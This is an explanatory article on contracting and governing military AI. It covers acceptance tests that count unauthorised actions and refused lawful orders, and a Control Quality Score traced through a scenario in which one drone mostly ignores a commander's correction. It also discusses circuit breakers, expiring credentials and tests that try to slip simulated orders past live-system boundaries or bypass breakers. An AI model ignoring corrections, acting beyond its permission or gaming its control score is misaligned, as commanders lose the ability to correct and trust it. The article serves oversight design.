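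Part of the disagreement is about reliability, which the two sides could test. A contract could forbid a model from directing weapons until it had passed an agreed number of trials run by the government. The Pentagon already evaluates each new Claude model without Anthropic's supervision. Testers should count two kinds of failure: acting without permission, and refusing an order that the commander had authority to give. If a model refused none of the lawful orders in 300 trials, that would suggest a refusal rate below about 1%, which would directly address the Pentagon's fear of refusals. Tests can't settle whether a supplier should have any say over a use that is lawful and works.

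The dispute also shows that contracts need a plan for replacing a supplier. Hegseth allowed six months, but people familiar with the matter told the BBC that Claude was still in use in October, after that deadline. Claude was deeply embedded in Maven, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. The Pentagon has since said that it no longer uses Anthropic's products, MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports. A replacement model needs its own acceptance test, which a navy switching suppliers during a war may be tempted to skip.

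### A running score for human control

An acceptance test ends when the buyer takes delivery. Sahoo proposes to keep measuring control during every mission, through a Control Quality Score that is part of his Agentic Military AI Governance Framework:

CQS = min(n₁, n₂, n₃, n₄, n₅, n₆)

Each of the six measures runs from 0 (no control) to 1 (full control):

- n₁: how closely the agent's interpretation of orders matches what the operator meant
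- n₂: how much of an intended correction the agent carried out, divided by a target
- n₃: how close the agent's beliefs are to the operator's, judged by the largest gap
- n₄: how much remains of a budget for actions that nobody can undo
- n₅: how recently the operator and the agent confirmed the situation with each other
- n₆: what share of a group of drones responds properly and follows its orders

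The lowest measure sets the score, so perfect communication can't make up for an ignored order. Above 0.8 the mission continues normally, and from 0.6 to 0.8 the operator checks more often. Below 0.6 the agent may take only reversible actions. Below 0.4 it may do little more than hold its position, and below 0.2 it must enter a safe state, for example by returning to base.

The table follows the score through Sahoo's river-crossing scenario.

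| Minute | What happens | Score | Lowest measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The mission starts | 0.92 | Corrections |
| 23 | Three drones believe the false data | 0.64 | Beliefs |
| 28 | One drone mostly ignores the commander's correction | 0.58 | Beliefs |
| 33 | The commander resets that drone's beliefs | 0.71 | Irreversible actions |
| 45 | A scheduled check confirms that all is well | 0.86 | Not given |

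The gap in beliefs sets the score at minute 28 because it is the worst measure, at 0.58. The disobedient drone gets 0.67, because it carried out 40% of the correction and Sahoo divides that by a target of 0.6. At the start and at minute 33, though, his figures fit a target of 1. With that target throughout, the ignored correction would score 0.40 and the drones would be on the edge of a much stricter level. A contract that used the score would have to fix the target in advance, or a supplier could improve its drone's score by lowering it.

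The score of 0.86 in the last line is also hard to explain. By minute 28 the drones had used 29% of their budget for irreversible actions, which left n₄ at 0.71. Total spending can't fall, so the score could have risen to 0.86 only if the commander had added to the budget, and the scenario includes no such decision.

Sahoo acknowledges that the measures still need calibration with real data and that an enemy could lower the score to make drones do less. Operators might also have too much to watch. The single number therefore isn't ready to control a weapon, but some of its parts could already go into an acceptance test. For example, Sahoo would certify an agent only if it carries out at least 90% of a large correction, such as an order to abort. That threshold is too lenient for the patrol drone. If it turns for home with its missile unlocked, it has carried out most of the order but not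 the most important part, so the test for a stop order needs to be pass or fail.

### Automatic pauses

Scoring one side's drones can't show whether two forces are provoking each other while each obeys its orders, as happened in RAND's deterrence game. *Preventing a flash war*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, borrows the circuit breaker from stock markets as a remedy. On 6 May 2010, trading programs reacting to one another helped send the Dow Jones share index down more than 9% within minutes. Markets then introduced circuit breakers for individual shares, which halt trading when a price moves too fast.

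The military version would measure how quickly a conflict is growing, perhaps by counting combatants, fronts and types of weapon. Past a set threshold, AI systems on all sides would pause or reduce their attacks but continue surveillance, so that commanders could see what was happening. A treaty would require every country to build this mechanism into its systems.

A stock exchange can halt everyone's trades because it runs the market, but no one has that control over a battlefield. The proposal acknowledges this, and also that an aggressor might take what it wants while staying below the threshold. It accepts the risk of a local defeat to avoid a larger war, but the country being invaded may not accept that risk. Checking compliance would be as hard as checking the autonomy settings in RAND's game.

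A navy could still put a circuit breaker on its own weapons without waiting for a treaty. The contract might require an AI weapon to lock after two shots at boats within ten minutes and stay locked until an officer renews its permission. In the Stanford game, this could have saved many of the militia crews, though not those hit by the first two shots. It would not have prevented the Patriot shootdowns, which were single engagements ten days apart. An enemy could also send decoy boats to use up the two shots before the real attack.

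Defence against incoming missiles would need an exemption from the breaker, since a pause could lead to the loss of the ship. But Patriot software misidentified a British Tornado as a missile, and a breaker with that exemption would have allowed the system to fire. Testers should therefore try to trigger the breaker with false tracks and to bypass it with aircraft mislabelled as missiles.

### Access that ends with the exercise

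Contracts should also cover the expiring credentials that keep a rehearsing agent away from live operations. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* recommends that these credentials specify the permitted effects, the responsible authority, and when the permission ends. The systems that receive the agent's requests must enforce these limits.

The article proposes an acceptance test for this boundary. Testers remove the exercise label from a report, replay an old briefing or send a simulated order towards a protected live system. They record what the systems blocked, what reached a person and how quickly people regained control. They also check whether a task continued after the agent that started it stopped. By the same arithmetic as for the drone, even if the live system blocks all of 60 independent attempts, up to 5% of such orders could still get through.

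An expiry time can create a hazard when an exercise runs late. If the patrol drone's permission ends at 17:00 while the drone is still in the air, the live control system may reject its next message. The drone should then lock the missile and fly the set route home, as it does when it loses its link.
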